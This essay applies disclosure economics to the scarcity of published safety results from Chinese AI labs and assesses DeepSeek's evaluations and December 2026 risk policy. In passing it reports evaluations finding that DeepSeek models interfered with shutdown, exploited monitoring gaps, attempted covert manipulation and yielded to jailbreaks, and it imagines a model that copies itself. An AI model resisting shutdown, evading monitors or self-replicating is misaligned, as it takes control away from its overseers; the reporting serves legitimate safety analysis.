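*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a monopolist who sells apples in closed boxes. Buyers can tell from a box's size that it holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller knows the exact number. The seller may withhold information but may not lie. If he says nothing, sensible buyers assume the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three" and charged more. If he says "at least six", they infer that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". He gains nothing by being vague, so he tells buyers the true number.

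In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) gets the same result for a salesman who can hide data about his product but can't misreport them. The buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to reveal everything that matters.

With many sellers, disclosure spreads from the best downwards, a process economists call unravelling. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates this with Stanford students whose grade averages range evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only students with 3.8 or more reveal their grades, the silent ones average 2.9. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would then do better by revealing theirs, which lowers the silent average to 2.45. This continues until only the very worst students have no reason to reveal their grades.

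If the argument applied to AI labs, the lab with the best safety results would publish first, the next best would follow to avoid being taken for a worse one, and so on until almost every lab had published and only the worst were silent. SemiAnalysis found safety results for only 3.6 percent of Chinese releases, so at least one of the argument's assumptions must be wrong for Chinese labs.

The argument assumes that publishing is free, that the audience knows the lab has results, that it can check what the lab says, and that it will reward good news. But some claims are hard to check. In another of Grossman's examples, a patient can verify which medical school a doctor attended, but not the claim "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world". A lab's assurance that it tested a model thoroughly is about as hard to verify, so a careful lab gains little by giving one. The other three assumptions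 matter even more.

### When publishing has a cost

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia showed that a cost of disclosure is enough to stop the unravelling. Suppose each lab has a quality between 0 and 1, based on how good its safety results are, and that labs are spread evenly over that range. The audience rewards each lab according to the quality it believes the lab has. Publishing proves a lab's quality but costs the lab an amount *c*, measured on the same scale.

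1. Labs above some threshold *T* publish, and the rest stay silent.
2. The audience can't tell the silent labs apart, so it treats each of them as average for the group, which is *T* / 2.
3. A lab exactly at the threshold does equally well either way. It gets *T* − *c* if it publishes and *T* / 2 if it doesn't.
4. Setting the two equal gives *T* = 2*c*.

So every lab with a quality below 2*c* stays silent. At a cost of 0.3, the silent labs are those below 0.6, and their average quality is 0.3. That is below the overall average of 0.5 but far from the worst possible, and some silent labs are better than average. Once the cost reaches 0.5, even the best lab has no reason to publish, so every lab stays silent and the audience learns nothing from their silence.

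Political risk can raise *c* even if officials hardly ever punish anyone. Suppose each lab sees a 3 percent chance that publishing will bring a penalty ten times as large as what it could gain from perfect results. The expected penalty is 0.3, which is enough to silence 60 percent of labs. So labs may fear being punished for publishing a safety test even though no such punishment is known.

Customers' lack of interest has the same effect as a higher cost of publishing. If the audience rewards quality only half as much, a cost of 0.25 works like one of 0.5, and nobody publishes. Modest political risk and indifferent buyers could therefore together stop every lab from publishing, though neither would alone.

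How much disclosure could hurt a lab also depends on the subject. The values in the table below are invented, but their order roughly follows the risks Chinese labs face in Beijing and Washington.

| What a lab could publish | Cost | Labs that stay silent | Average quality of silent labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of the dangers it tests for | 0.05 | Below 0.1 | 0.05 |
| How often its model refuses dangerous requests | 0.15 | Below 0.3 | 0.15 |
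| An account of a leak of user data | 0.4 | Below 0.8 | 0.4 |
| A record score for hacking | 0.5 or more | All | 0.5 |

If these estimates of the burden of disclosure are anywhere near right, an outsider should think much worse of a lab that won't list its tests than of one that won't publish a hacking score. Grossman's argument nearly works for the list, because publishing it is so small a burden.

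Smith notes a common criticism of Verrecchia's model, that the cost ought to depend on what the firm has to disclose. This matters for dangerous capabilities, since a government is more likely to restrict a model that is very good at hacking than one that is mediocre. Smith cites work by Alfred Wagenhofer from 1990 on firms whose good news might provoke somebody to act against them. In some cases only firms with middling news disclose it. A missing hacking score could then mean that the model is hopeless at hacking or that it is alarmingly good. (Z.ai advertised GLM-5.3's hacking scores, so not every lab behaves this way.)

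Labs may also prefer an industry in which nobody publishes. In Verrecchia's model, disclosure shifts reputation from silent firms to those that publish but doesn't raise the average, so the firms as a group lose whatever they spend on it. Smith points out that a firm would rather commit in advance never to disclose. A custom of not publishing would serve much the same purpose for the nine Chinese developers, even if none of them had bad results to hide.

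### When nobody knows whether the lab tested

Verrecchia assumes that every firm has something to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers sometimes withhold news that would move the share price but would not affect the firm's future earnings. One answer, which Smith works through, is that investors don't know whether the manager has any news, so a manager with bad news can keep quiet and look like one who has none.

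Smith gives the example of drug trials. Results arrive at unpredictable times, so investors can't tell whether a silent company has a failed trial or is still waiting for the data. Similarly, if a lab gets alarming results from a bioweapons test and stays silent, outsiders can't tell it apart from labs that never ran one. Those labs can't easily prove that they didn't run the test, and are unlikely to want to.

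Suppose a share *p* of labs have no results and qualities are still spread evenly from 0 to 1. If publishing is free, Smith's equations give a threshold of √*p* / (1 + √*p*). When half the labs have no results, labs with results above about 0.41 publish them and all others stay silent. About 29 percent of the silent labs are then hiding below-average test results. The threshold never rises above 0.5, because a lab with better-than-average results always gains by publishing them.

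Dye's explanation and Verrecchia's can produce the same public record. If every Chinese release had been tested and the cost of publishing were the only reason for silence, as in Verrecchia's explanation, a cost of 0.48 would leave just 3.6 percent of releases with published results. If publishing were free and the only obstacle were doubt about who had tested, as in Dye's, the same 3.6 percent would mean that labs had left about 93 percent of releases untested.

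| | Only cost keeps labs silent | Only doubt about testing keeps labs silent |
|---|---|---|
| Releases that labs tested | 100% | 7% |
| Tested releases with published results | 3.6% | About 51% |
| All releases with published results | 3.6% | 3.6% |

Both cases are unrealistic, and the exact figures depend on the assumption that qualities are evenly spread. But the cases show that even a careful count of published results is not enough on its own to tell how much testing goes on.

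Smith advises choosing between the models by asking whether the firm clearly has the information. If it does, the cost of disclosure better explains its silence. Verrecchia's model therefore suits content safety, because a lab that has filed a chatbot with regulators almost certainly has content-safety scores. No binding rule clearly requires tests for frontier risks such as pathogens, so outsiders don't know whether a lab has results. Dye's model, which allows for that uncertainty, is a better starting point there, so the same lab can be silent about the two subjects for different reasons.

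Dye's model probably overrates labs that don't test, because it treats a firm with no information to disclose as average. A lab that never looks for dangerous behaviour has less chance to fix it, so its AI models may well be worse than average. If so, a lab with mediocre results would have more reason to publish them than Dye's model implies.

### Putting a number on silence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, turns these ideas into an estimate. For example, if 100 of 200 labs tested a model for some danger, the starting estimate that any one lab tested is 50 percent. This example assumes that labs that did not test publish nothing.

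Suppose 100 of 200 labs tested their models. If testers publish 5 percent of the time, five labs publish results and 195 stay silent. Of the silent labs, 95 tested, or 49 percent, so an observer learns almost nothing from a lab's silence. If testers publish 80 percent of the time, only 120 labs are silent, and 20 of them tested, or 17 percent. Silence is then fairly strong evidence that a lab did not test.

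The likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence. It is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. If *r* is the share of testing labs that publish their results, silence is 1 / (1 − *r*) times as probable from a lab that did not test as from one that did. The ratio is about 1.05 when *r* is 5 percent and 5 when *r* is 80 percent.

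| Starting estimate that the lab tested | *r* = 5% | *r* = 20% | *r* = 50% | *r* = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19% | 17% | 11% | 5% |
| 50% | 49% | 44% | 33% | 17% |
| 80% | 79% | 76% | 67% | 44% |

Two people can correctly calculate the chance that a lab runs safety tests, given that it has published no safety test results, and get 5 percent and 79 percent, because they make different assumptions about how common testing is and how often labs that test publish their results.

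Nobody has measured *r* for frontier risk in China, since that would require a list of the tests that labs ran and kept private. SemiAnalysis's 3.6 percent is the share of all releases, tested or not, that have published results, so it equals the share of releases that labs tested multiplied by *r*. That means *r* would be 3.6 percent if labs tested every release and 36 percent if they tested one in ten.

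If labs tested half of the 857 releases, SemiAnalysis's count implies that they published about 7 percent of the results. If they had published 80 percent, SemiAnalysis would have found results for 40 percent of releases. So the fall from 50 to 17 percent can't describe the average Chinese release, though it might describe a particular lab or kind of test.

A single silent release, picked at random from the count, should therefore lower a well-founded estimate by at most 3.6 percentage points. Publication is so rare that observers should judge an ordinary release almost entirely on other evidence, such as the lab's research papers, its staff and its legal obligations.

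Silence is stronger evidence that a lab did not test when that lab or similar ones usually publish after testing. The five American companies in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index had published risk tests in 22 of 25 areas. For that group, *r*, the chance of publishing after testing, must be at least 88 percent, so a missing result is at least eight times as probable if the company did not test. Z.ai published at least one safety result every year from 2022, so a year without one would be more worrying from Z.ai than from a lab that had never published.

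### Where readers of silence go wrong

#### Counting every silent release

Suppose a lab tests either all its models or none, and that labs that test publish results for 5 percent of their releases. If the estimated probability that the lab tests starts at 50 percent, it falls to 49 percent after one release without published results. After a hundred such releases, it would fall to 0.6 percent if each release were independent evidence.

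But a lab doesn't decide separately for each release whether to publish its test results. An executive may have decided years ago to keep them inside the company. Suppose half of the labs that test never publish results, while the other half publish them for one release in ten. The average is still 5 percent, but repeated silence from one lab is now weaker evidence that it doesn't test, because half of the labs that do test would stay silent however many models they released.

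| Silent releases | Estimate if each release is independent | Estimate if half of testers never publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 49% |
| 10 | 37% | 40% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 33% |

On these assumptions, the estimate would stay at about 33 percent no matter how many more silent releases the lab made. The extra releases would mostly show that the lab has a policy of silence, which labs that test can also have. A large number of small models and snapshots, like Alibaba's 238 releases, is therefore much weaker evidence than it appears.

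#### Treating silence as proof

*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that Chinese companies should test for dangerous capabilities before release and states that they are not doing so. As evidence, it points to DeepSeek's lack of documented safety testing, but undocumented tests may still have taken place, and unnamed sources said in 2025 that DeepSeek had run some. China Economic Review's summary of the 3.6 percent figure is more careful, noting that companies could have tested privately.

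A lab may test its models without publishing the results, so silence doesn't prove that it hasn't tested them. The author may still be right about most Chinese companies, but the argument has to rest on other evidence, which suggests that they do little work on the risks of biological weapons or loss of control.

If labs that test publish their results even occasionally, a lab's silence is weak evidence that it hasn't tested. A reader who follows the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" and leaves their estimate unchanged makes a small error, which grows the more often such labs publish.

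#### Excusing every silence as political

A lab's fear of the authorities should excuse a missing result only to the extent that publishing it would be risky, and that risk differs a great deal between a hacking score and a refusal rate. If sympathetic observers accept the excuse for every missing result, nothing the lab withholds could ever count against it.

If a lab publishes capability scores freely but no safety results, general secrecy can't explain the omission, because a secretive lab would withhold both. Fear of officials explains it poorly too, since the scores most likely to alarm Beijing or Washington are often the ones the lab has chosen to advertise.

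Silence about safety is stronger evidence that a lab did not test if the lab is usually open, and Bayes' rule shows how much stronger. Suppose a lab is equally likely to be secretive or open, and that a secretive lab would publish 5 percent of its safety tests and an open lab 60 percent. If the starting estimate that the lab tested is 50 percent, its silence lowers that to 40 percent. Now suppose the lab also publishes detailed capability scores, which an open lab is nine times as likely to do as a secretive one. The lab is then probably open, so the estimate falls to 31 percent.

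All these numbers are invented. The drop is moderate because capability scores help sell a model and safety scores often don't, so a lab may have both and publish only the capability scores. The pattern rules out one excuse, but a reader still needs other evidence to tell whether the lab didn't test, disliked what it found or saw no commercial reason to publish.

#### Assuming that a few good results are typical

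Labs also publish only some of their results. In a variant of his sales model, Milgrom supposes that the buyer can absorb only a few pieces of data, so the salesman picks the most favourable. The buyer should then assume that each missing piece is no better than the worst one shown. If a lab reports refusal rates of 99, 97 and 92 percent on three of ten standard tests, a cautious reader would expect no more than 92 percent on the other seven.

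Assuming that unreported results were bad is probably too harsh if the lab never ran the other tests, or if it chose three familiar benchmarks without looking at the scores. The assumption is sensible if the lab reports different benchmarks from one model to the next. If a benchmark in the last report is missing from the new one, it is worth asking the lab why.

Smith reports that managers volunteer bad news more often than the same models can explain, perhaps to build a reputation for candour or to avoid lawsuits. A lab that publishes an embarrassing result about its own AI model may have similar motives. Whatever the lab's motives, such a result is far better evidence of real testing than another high score.

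### Testing and accountability

A lab that says nothing about its testing may still have an excellent testing team, but its silence keeps the public from holding it to account. People can't check a test they have never heard of, compare it with a later claim or find out whether managers released the model despite a bad result.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that disclosure creates a record against which outsiders can check a company's later claims and conduct. They write about models that labs use for their own research, but the point applies equally to publicly released models. If a lab reports that its model refused 95 percent of dangerous requests and that the successor refused 70 percent, customers can ask what changed, which they wouldn't know to do if the lab had reported neither figure.

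Outsiders also find faults that a developer has missed. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein of the evaluation group METR, who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI have also given British and American government testers access to unreleased versions of their safety filters. The testers found ways around them, and the companies used the findings to strengthen the filters. A lab that keeps its tests to itself loses this help, so even thorough private testing is less useful than it could be.

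Labs can become accountable in ways other than publishing. Charnock and colleagues recommend high-level summaries for the public and fuller reports for regulators or trusted third parties, partly to protect trade secrets. Chinese filings already provide some of this reporting for content safety, but not for frontier risk. A contract with an independent tester could fill some of that gap if the tester is free to publish.

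This distinction limits how far political risk can excuse a lab's silence. A real threat from officials is a good reason not to conclude that a silent lab skipped its tests. But it does not make the lab more accountable, because the public knows just as little about the tests whether the lab is silent out of fear or carelessness. A company choosing a model can sometimes get the results by asking for them in confidence, but other people affected by the model's release cannot.

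### How much weight to give each observation

The strengths below are estimates of how much more probable an observation is if the conclusion is true than if it is false. "Weak" means less than twice as probable, "moderate" means two to five times, and "strong" means more than five times. "None" means the observation is about equally probable either way.

| Observation | Conclusion it might support | Strength |
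|---|---|---|
| One release has no results, and the lab seldom publishes any | The lab did not test that model | Weak |
| A hundred releases from one lab have no results | The lab has a policy or habit of not publishing | Strong |
| The same hundred releases | The lab does not test its models | Weak to moderate |
| A lab that usually publishes results stops | It skipped the tests or disliked the results | Moderate |
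| A lab with a filed chatbot publishes no content-safety scores | It did not test the chatbot's content | None |
| A lab publishes no hacking score for a strong model | The model is poor at hacking | None |
| A lab publishes detailed capability scores but no safety results | General secrecy does not explain the gap | Strong |
| The same pattern | The lab did not run safety tests | Moderate |
| A lab won't list the dangers it tests for or name who can stop a release | It has no settled procedure | Moderate |
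| A lab claims thorough testing but gives no figures | It ran tests for frontier risk | Weak |
| Unnamed sources describe private tests | The tests took place | Moderate |
| A lab publishes a bad result about its own named model | It runs real tests and reports more than good news | Strong |
| A lab publishes nothing, for whatever reason | The public cannot check its testing | Certain |

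## A worked judgment of DeepSeek

Between December 2024 and December 2026, DeepSeek released two major models without safety results, published a full safety evaluation of one of them, released more models without such results, and then issued a risk policy. An outsider judging the lab would have had different evidence at each stage, and we can check those earlier judgments against the later disclosures.

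### V3 and R1

DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 with open weights and a long technical report. The report described the model's design, gave the amount of training data and computing time, and compared V3's scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge with those of rival models. It included no evaluation of dangerous capabilities and no measurement of how often V3 complied with harmful requests. That month, DeepSeek also signed the AI Industry Alliance's pledge to red-team models before each release.

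R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous, followed on 20 January 2025. Its technical report also had no safety results, but it mentioned safety training in passing. DeepSeek explained that R1 did worse than V3 on a Chinese factual quiz because, after that training, R1 refused to answer some of the questions.

An observer in January 2025 could fairly have ruled out general secrecy, since DeepSeek was unusually open about its engineering. The remark about the quiz showed that somebody had trained R1 to refuse some requests, and the rules on public chatbots made it almost certain that DeepSeek had run content tests. The best guess was that DeepSeek had done little or nothing about frontier risks, but claiming that it did no safety work at all would have gone too far.

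### The evaluation in *Nature*

On 17 September 2025, 240 days after R1's launch, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed paper on the model, with a safety evaluation in the supplementary material. DeepSeek had run R1 on several public benchmarks for harmful answers, discrimination and needless refusals. It had also written its own questions in Chinese and English, tested the model in dozens of other languages and tried a large collection of jailbreaks.

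For comparison, DeepSeek ran the same kinds of test on V3, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It tested its own models both alone and with the filter used in its hosted service. The filter checks conversations for risky keywords and sends suspicious conversations to a language model for review.

R1 alone was about average for safety, roughly level with GPT-4o, and considerably safer with the filter. Jailbreaks made every model much less safe, especially the open ones. DeepSeek also acknowledged that a jailbroken R1 could produce dangerous material such as plans for making explosives, that R1's reasoning ability could make such plans more workable, and that others could weaken its protections by training it further.

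A lab that publishes such things about its own model has almost certainly run real tests. But these tests mostly measured what R1 would refuse, not how much it could help somebody grow a pathogen or break into a network. The paper confirmed January's guess about content testing but did not settle the guess about frontier risk.

DeepSeek must have run at least the comparison with Claude 3.7 Sonnet after launching R1, because Anthropic released that model five weeks later. *Nature*'s news story on the paper reported that the team had added details about safety in response to reviewers. Peer review probably drew out some of the disclosure and may have prompted some of the tests. A guess in January that no comparable evaluation existed may well have been right at the time.

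### The evaluation nobody has seen

In the same month that the *Nature* paper appeared, the South China Morning Post reported on a private frontier-risk evaluation. Chang and Hsiao, summarising the report, say that the evaluation assessed risks to public safety and social stability, and that DeepSeek could not be reached for comment. China's content standards also use the phrase "social stability", so the evaluation may have overlapped with ordinary content testing, even though the newspaper called it a frontier-risk evaluation.

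At the time, it was reasonable to think that DeepSeek had probably run more tests than those published in *Nature*, but not to credit it with any particular one. Later disclosures have neither confirmed nor contradicted that view. DeepSeek's 2026 policy describes a testing procedure, but it is little evidence of what the company did in 2025.

### From V3.1 to V4

DeepSeek released V3.1 in August 2025, about four weeks before the *Nature* paper appeared. The paper must have been nearly finished by then, so the lab had a working safety-testing method, people who could apply it and earlier scores for comparison. Even so, DeepSeek published no safety results with V3.1 or at launch for the V4 family, which began in April 2026.

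This silence is harder to excuse than the silence about V3, because DeepSeek plainly knew how to run the tests. Fear of officials doesn't explain it well either, at least for refusal rates, which DeepSeek had already published in a famous journal without any known penalty. By mid-2026 it was fair to conclude that DeepSeek could test for ordinary harms and would publish the results when a journal expected them, but had no habit of publishing them at launch. The F that the Future of Life Institute gave it for risk assessment that July was fair as a grade for disclosure.

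DeepSeek apparently improved its models' safety without publishing the evidence at launch, so the lack of evidence did not mean that it was doing no safety work on V4. Concordia AI found that V4 Pro 0813, the August version, was substantially safer than the April one. Reuters reports that Fangcun AI's tests of V4.1 Flash also found stronger safety controls than in earlier versions, although the model could still exploit gaps in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks.

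Concordia's assessment, which DeepSeek commissioned, filled in much of what was missing. It compared V4 Pro 0813 with its predecessor and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The main findings, apart from the shutdown tests, were:

- V4 Pro could help users find and exploit security holes but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.
- It beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks and could help with practical laboratory problems.
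- Its attempts at covert manipulation were easier to spot than its predecessor's. It had become more reluctant to persuade people on harmful topics, though it was still clearly less reluctant than the other models.
- Its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when attackers adapted their jailbreaks to it. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, depending on the danger.

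This is the strongest safety disclosure DeepSeek has contributed to. It came out on 25 November, 104 days after the date in the version's name, so anyone who installed the model in its first three months did so without it.

### The policy of 3 December 2026

On the evening of 3 December, DeepSeek posted the 12-page "DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary" in the transparency centre on its website. By the next day it was gone, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) by the Shanghai news outlet Guancha (观察者网). Guancha printed pictures of the page from both days and described the document from copies that users had saved, but gave no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may be correcting the text, may have posted it too early, or may have changed its mind. Outsiders can still use the saved copies to compare the lab's conduct with what it wrote, but they can't be sure DeepSeek stands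 by the document until it returns.

The policy covers four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. For each, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, uses deception to explain the second question. A model that could deceive people but shows no tendency to do so is a different case from one that does.

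DeepSeek approves models separately for its hosted service and for release as downloadable weights. The service's filters do not come with the weights, so every model intended for open release has to be tested in all four areas without the filters. DeepSeek had already tested R1 with and without its filter for the *Nature* paper, so this part of the policy extends something it is known to have done.

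DeepSeek compares a model with rival models to determine how much scrutiny it gets before open release. DeepSeek makes the comparison separately in each area, so the model's overall ranking does not matter (TechNode, *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights*, 2026).

| Tier | How the model compares in one area | What DeepSeek requires before releasing the weights |
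|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, tests without filters and the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | Level with or above the closed frontier | A red-line analysis showing a safety margin, which DeepSeek records internally, and the committee's approval |

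A red-line analysis assesses how close the model comes to a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. At L2, DeepSeek must also consider releasing the model in stages and should prefer safeguards that still work after someone downloads it. According to 智东西's detailed account of the document, DeepSeek will not release any model if it judges the remaining risk unacceptable.

The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee may invite outside experts when necessary, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. ChinaTechNews adds that DeepSeek requires the teams that evaluate models to be independent of those that manage releases.

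DeepSeek also promises a model card with every general-purpose model. Each card should confirm that DeepSeek evaluated the model under the policy and name the risks it covered. It should also summarise the results, including any from outside testers, and explain why DeepSeek released the model. If the lab keeps this promise, all its launches will come with at least some model-specific safety results.

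### An invented model in the tiers

Suppose DeepSeek finishes a model called X and scores its dangerous abilities out of 100. All the numbers here are invented.

| Area | X | Best open-weight rival | Best closed rival | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 70 | 65 | 80 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological weapons | 55 | 60 | 75 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 50 | 58 | 72 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 74 | 62 | 73 | L3 |

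1. DeepSeek tests X with the service's filters on, finds the risk acceptable and launches it as a hosted chatbot.
2. It tests X again without the filters, because it also wants to release the weights.
3. The L2 score for cyberattacks triggers a red-line analysis. DeepSeek retrains X to refuse more hacking requests, since a filter on the website would do nothing for a downloaded copy.
4. The L3 score for loss of control requires a safety margin. The red-line analysis finds that X can copy itself to other computers too reliably, so there is no margin.
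5. DeepSeek keeps the weights back. It can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, options that 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) lists.

Six months later, a competitor releases an open-weight model that scores 75 for both cyberattacks and loss of control, while the best closed models have reached 90. X has not changed and can still copy itself, but it is now below the strongest open-weight model in every area. That makes it an L1 model, so DeepSeek could release the weights after the usual assessment, with no red-line analysis. Only the general rule against unacceptable risk could still prevent the release.

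The tiers also break down if open models catch up with closed ones. If the best open-weight model scored 80 and the best closed model 78, a model that scored 79 would meet the definitions of both L1 and L3. This may happen soon in hacking, where GLM-5.3 slightly outscored Anthropic's Mythos 5 on one benchmark.

### How far the policy binds DeepSeek

Tiers that move with the competition can be reasonably defended, because if attackers can already download an equally dangerous model, one more adds little to what they can do. DeepSeek's risk estimates are supposed to record both this marginal contribution and the cumulative one, so the company has evidently thought about how releases add up.

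But the argument works less well if several labs adopt the same rule. The first lab to release a stronger open model has to do a red-line analysis, and the other labs can then release something slightly weaker without one. The field could pass a red line in small steps, with only the leader at each step required to check for it. A fixed limit would avoid this, because a competitor's release would not change it.

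The tiers would also have made little difference to V4 Pro 0813. Concordia found its dangerous capabilities to be below those of the best open-weight models in every area it tested, which would make it L1 in all of them. The model would therefore have needed neither a red-line analysis nor the committee's approval, even though it interfered with shutdown in many of Concordia's tests. Concordia warns that lower dangerous capabilities do not necessarily mean lower risk in use. For DeepSeek's current models, then, the tests without filters and the promised model cards matter more than the tiers.

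If a later model reaches L3, outsiders will have trouble checking the decision. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek relies on expert judgment rather than fixed numerical limits, and it has not committed to publishing the full analysis of a model's safety margin. Relying on judgment is defensible because nobody has a good way to measure how close a model is to enabling a pandemic, but keeping the analysis private is harder to defend. If DeepSeek released an L3 model, the public might learn that the committee had found a margin but not how wide it was or how many members disagreed.

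Some committee members also work in teams that benefit from a launch. The separation between evaluators and release managers should help, but it is an internal rule that outsiders can't observe. 刘 doubts whether AI companies will strictly follow promises they wrote themselves when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

DeepSeek also counts its licences among the safeguards for open weights, and says the licence and acceptable-use terms will cover all the harms in the policy. But ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek mainly uses the MIT licence, which lets people use a model for any purpose. Unless DeepSeek adds enforceable terms, the licence will hardly restrain anyone who downloads the weights, and criminals would ignore the terms anyway.

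DeepSeek's case for releasing weights at all is better than its licensing plan. It argues that open models speed up research and innovation, let outsiders examine how a model behaves, and reduce dependence on any single provider. It also argues that they let organisations keep data on their own computers, which is a real benefit to a hospital that cannot send patient records abroad. Its argument that defenders can adapt an open model to their own systems is weaker when the model is very good at hacking, because attackers can adapt it too. DeepSeek acknowledges that it loses much of its control once the weights are out, and its answer is to decide model by model which release channel is suitable. That is sensible, provided that it sometimes decides against open release.

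Judging by the evidence so far, DeepSeek has people who understand frontier risk and has written down a reasonable procedure for handling it. There is no public evidence yet that it has put a model through the whole procedure, and there are no later disclosures to check this judgment against.

### Where the wording comes from

Parts of the policy closely match earlier texts from Europe and China. The most important of these texts is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which names four systemic risks that developers must always consider. They are the same as DeepSeek's four, except that the EU groups radiological and nuclear weapons with chemical and biological ones.

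| What DeepSeek wrote | Closest earlier text | How close it is |
|---|---|---|
| A definition of loss of control | EU Code of Practice | Seven of the same behaviours in the same order, from "self-reasoning" to building AI systems autonomously |
| How a model could help with chemical or biological weapons | EU Code of Practice | The same six stages in the same order: design, development, acquisition, release, distribution and use |
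| Reasons to protect models from intruders | EU Code of Practice | The same three: unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft |
| An ethics committee of at least seven | China's 2023 ethics-review measures | The same minimum size and the same official term for "science and technology ethics" |
| Five red lines, each defined by environment, source of threat and enabling capability | Framework 2.0 from Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory | DeepSeek refers to it by name |
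| Tiers L1 to L3 | None of these texts | Apparently DeepSeek's own |

新京报's *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (2026) reproduces DeepSeek's definition of loss of control, which is practically a translation of the one in the EU document. Both list the same seven behaviours in the same order, which is unlikely to be a coincidence, so someone who worked on DeepSeek's policy, or on a text it borrowed from, had the EU document to hand.

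DeepSeek's vocabulary fits this too. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* (2026) reports that the policy equates "systemic risk" with "frontier risk" and links them to "high-impact" capabilities with both civilian and harmful uses. "Systemic risk" and "high-impact capabilities" are central terms in the EU's AI Act, while Chinese regulators write more about *anquan* (safety or security).

DeepSeek's borrowing from Chinese ethics rules is just as visible but shows less about its priorities, because the law requires a committee for ethically sensitive AI research. The 2023 measures also call for some members from outside the institution. If DeepSeek's committee consists only of its own staff, with outsiders as occasional guests, it may have to add an outside member to comply.

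DeepSeek took the red lines from Concordia's framework but not the way of applying them. The framework's first version placed every model in a green, yellow or red zone, regardless of what competitors had released. DeepSeek first compares a model with rival models, and uses the red lines only if that comparison puts it in L2 or L3. A model can therefore be classed as L1 without anyone having checked which zone it would be in.

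### How much EU law explains

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties apply even if the developer releases the model's weights. The Code of Practice is voluntary, but following it is the standard way to show compliance. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, though developers have until August 2027 to comply for models on the market before August 2025.

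The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate is six operations for each active parameter and each token of training text. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the total was

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴,

or about a third of the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, but V3 would not have qualified automatically. A successor that took just over three times as much computing would.

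Even a developer that follows the Code has to publish only summaries of its framework and model reports, and only where they are needed to assess or reduce the risks. It sends the full documents to the EU's AI Office. EU law therefore leads companies mainly to report privately, as Chinese filing rules do, but about frontier risk rather than content. A "policy summary" is what one would expect a company in this position to publish, although companies outside the EU's reach publish summaries too.

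The matching phrases show that the EU's text influenced DeepSeek's policy, but not that DeepSeek wrote the policy to comply with EU law. DeepSeek may have copied good definitions from a well-known document, or received them from an adviser. Concordia, for example, knows the European rules well. It called its DeepSeek report a "systemic risk assessment", and the AI Office chose Concordia as one of 20 organisations for a 2026 workshop on standards for outside evaluators.

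The Code asks developers for measurable risk tiers based mainly on a model's capabilities, whereas DeepSeek's tiers depend on its rivals. The Code also normally expects independent outside evaluation. DeepSeek promises to summarise outside tests but does not seem to promise to commission them each time. ChinaTechNews warns that organisations subject to the AI Act may still have to test downloaded DeepSeek models themselves before using them for high-risk purposes.

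### Why December 2026?

DeepSeek has not explained why it published the policy when it did. Concordia's assessment came out eight days earlier and used similar categories, so DeepSeek probably planned the two together. If so, it decided to publish weeks or months before December, since Concordia needed time to design and run its tests.

Chinese press coverage linked the policy to events elsewhere in the industry. On 18 November OpenAI described how it manages risk and disclosed that it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards. At the end of the month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January. Guancha adds that Alibaba and Tencent had recently announced steps to make their advanced models less useful for cyberattacks. These events may have influenced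 the policy's date, but most came too late to have prompted the work on it.

Other motives are plausible, but the only evidence for them is timing. DeepSeek had just raised money and reportedly wants to list its shares. The CAC was looking into its handling of user data, and two House committees had published their report on Chinese models on 20 November. Officials in Beijing had discussed limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models, and a lab might hope to persuade them that this is unnecessary by restricting its own releases. DeepSeek may also expect its next model to reach L2 or L3 in some area and want a procedure ready.

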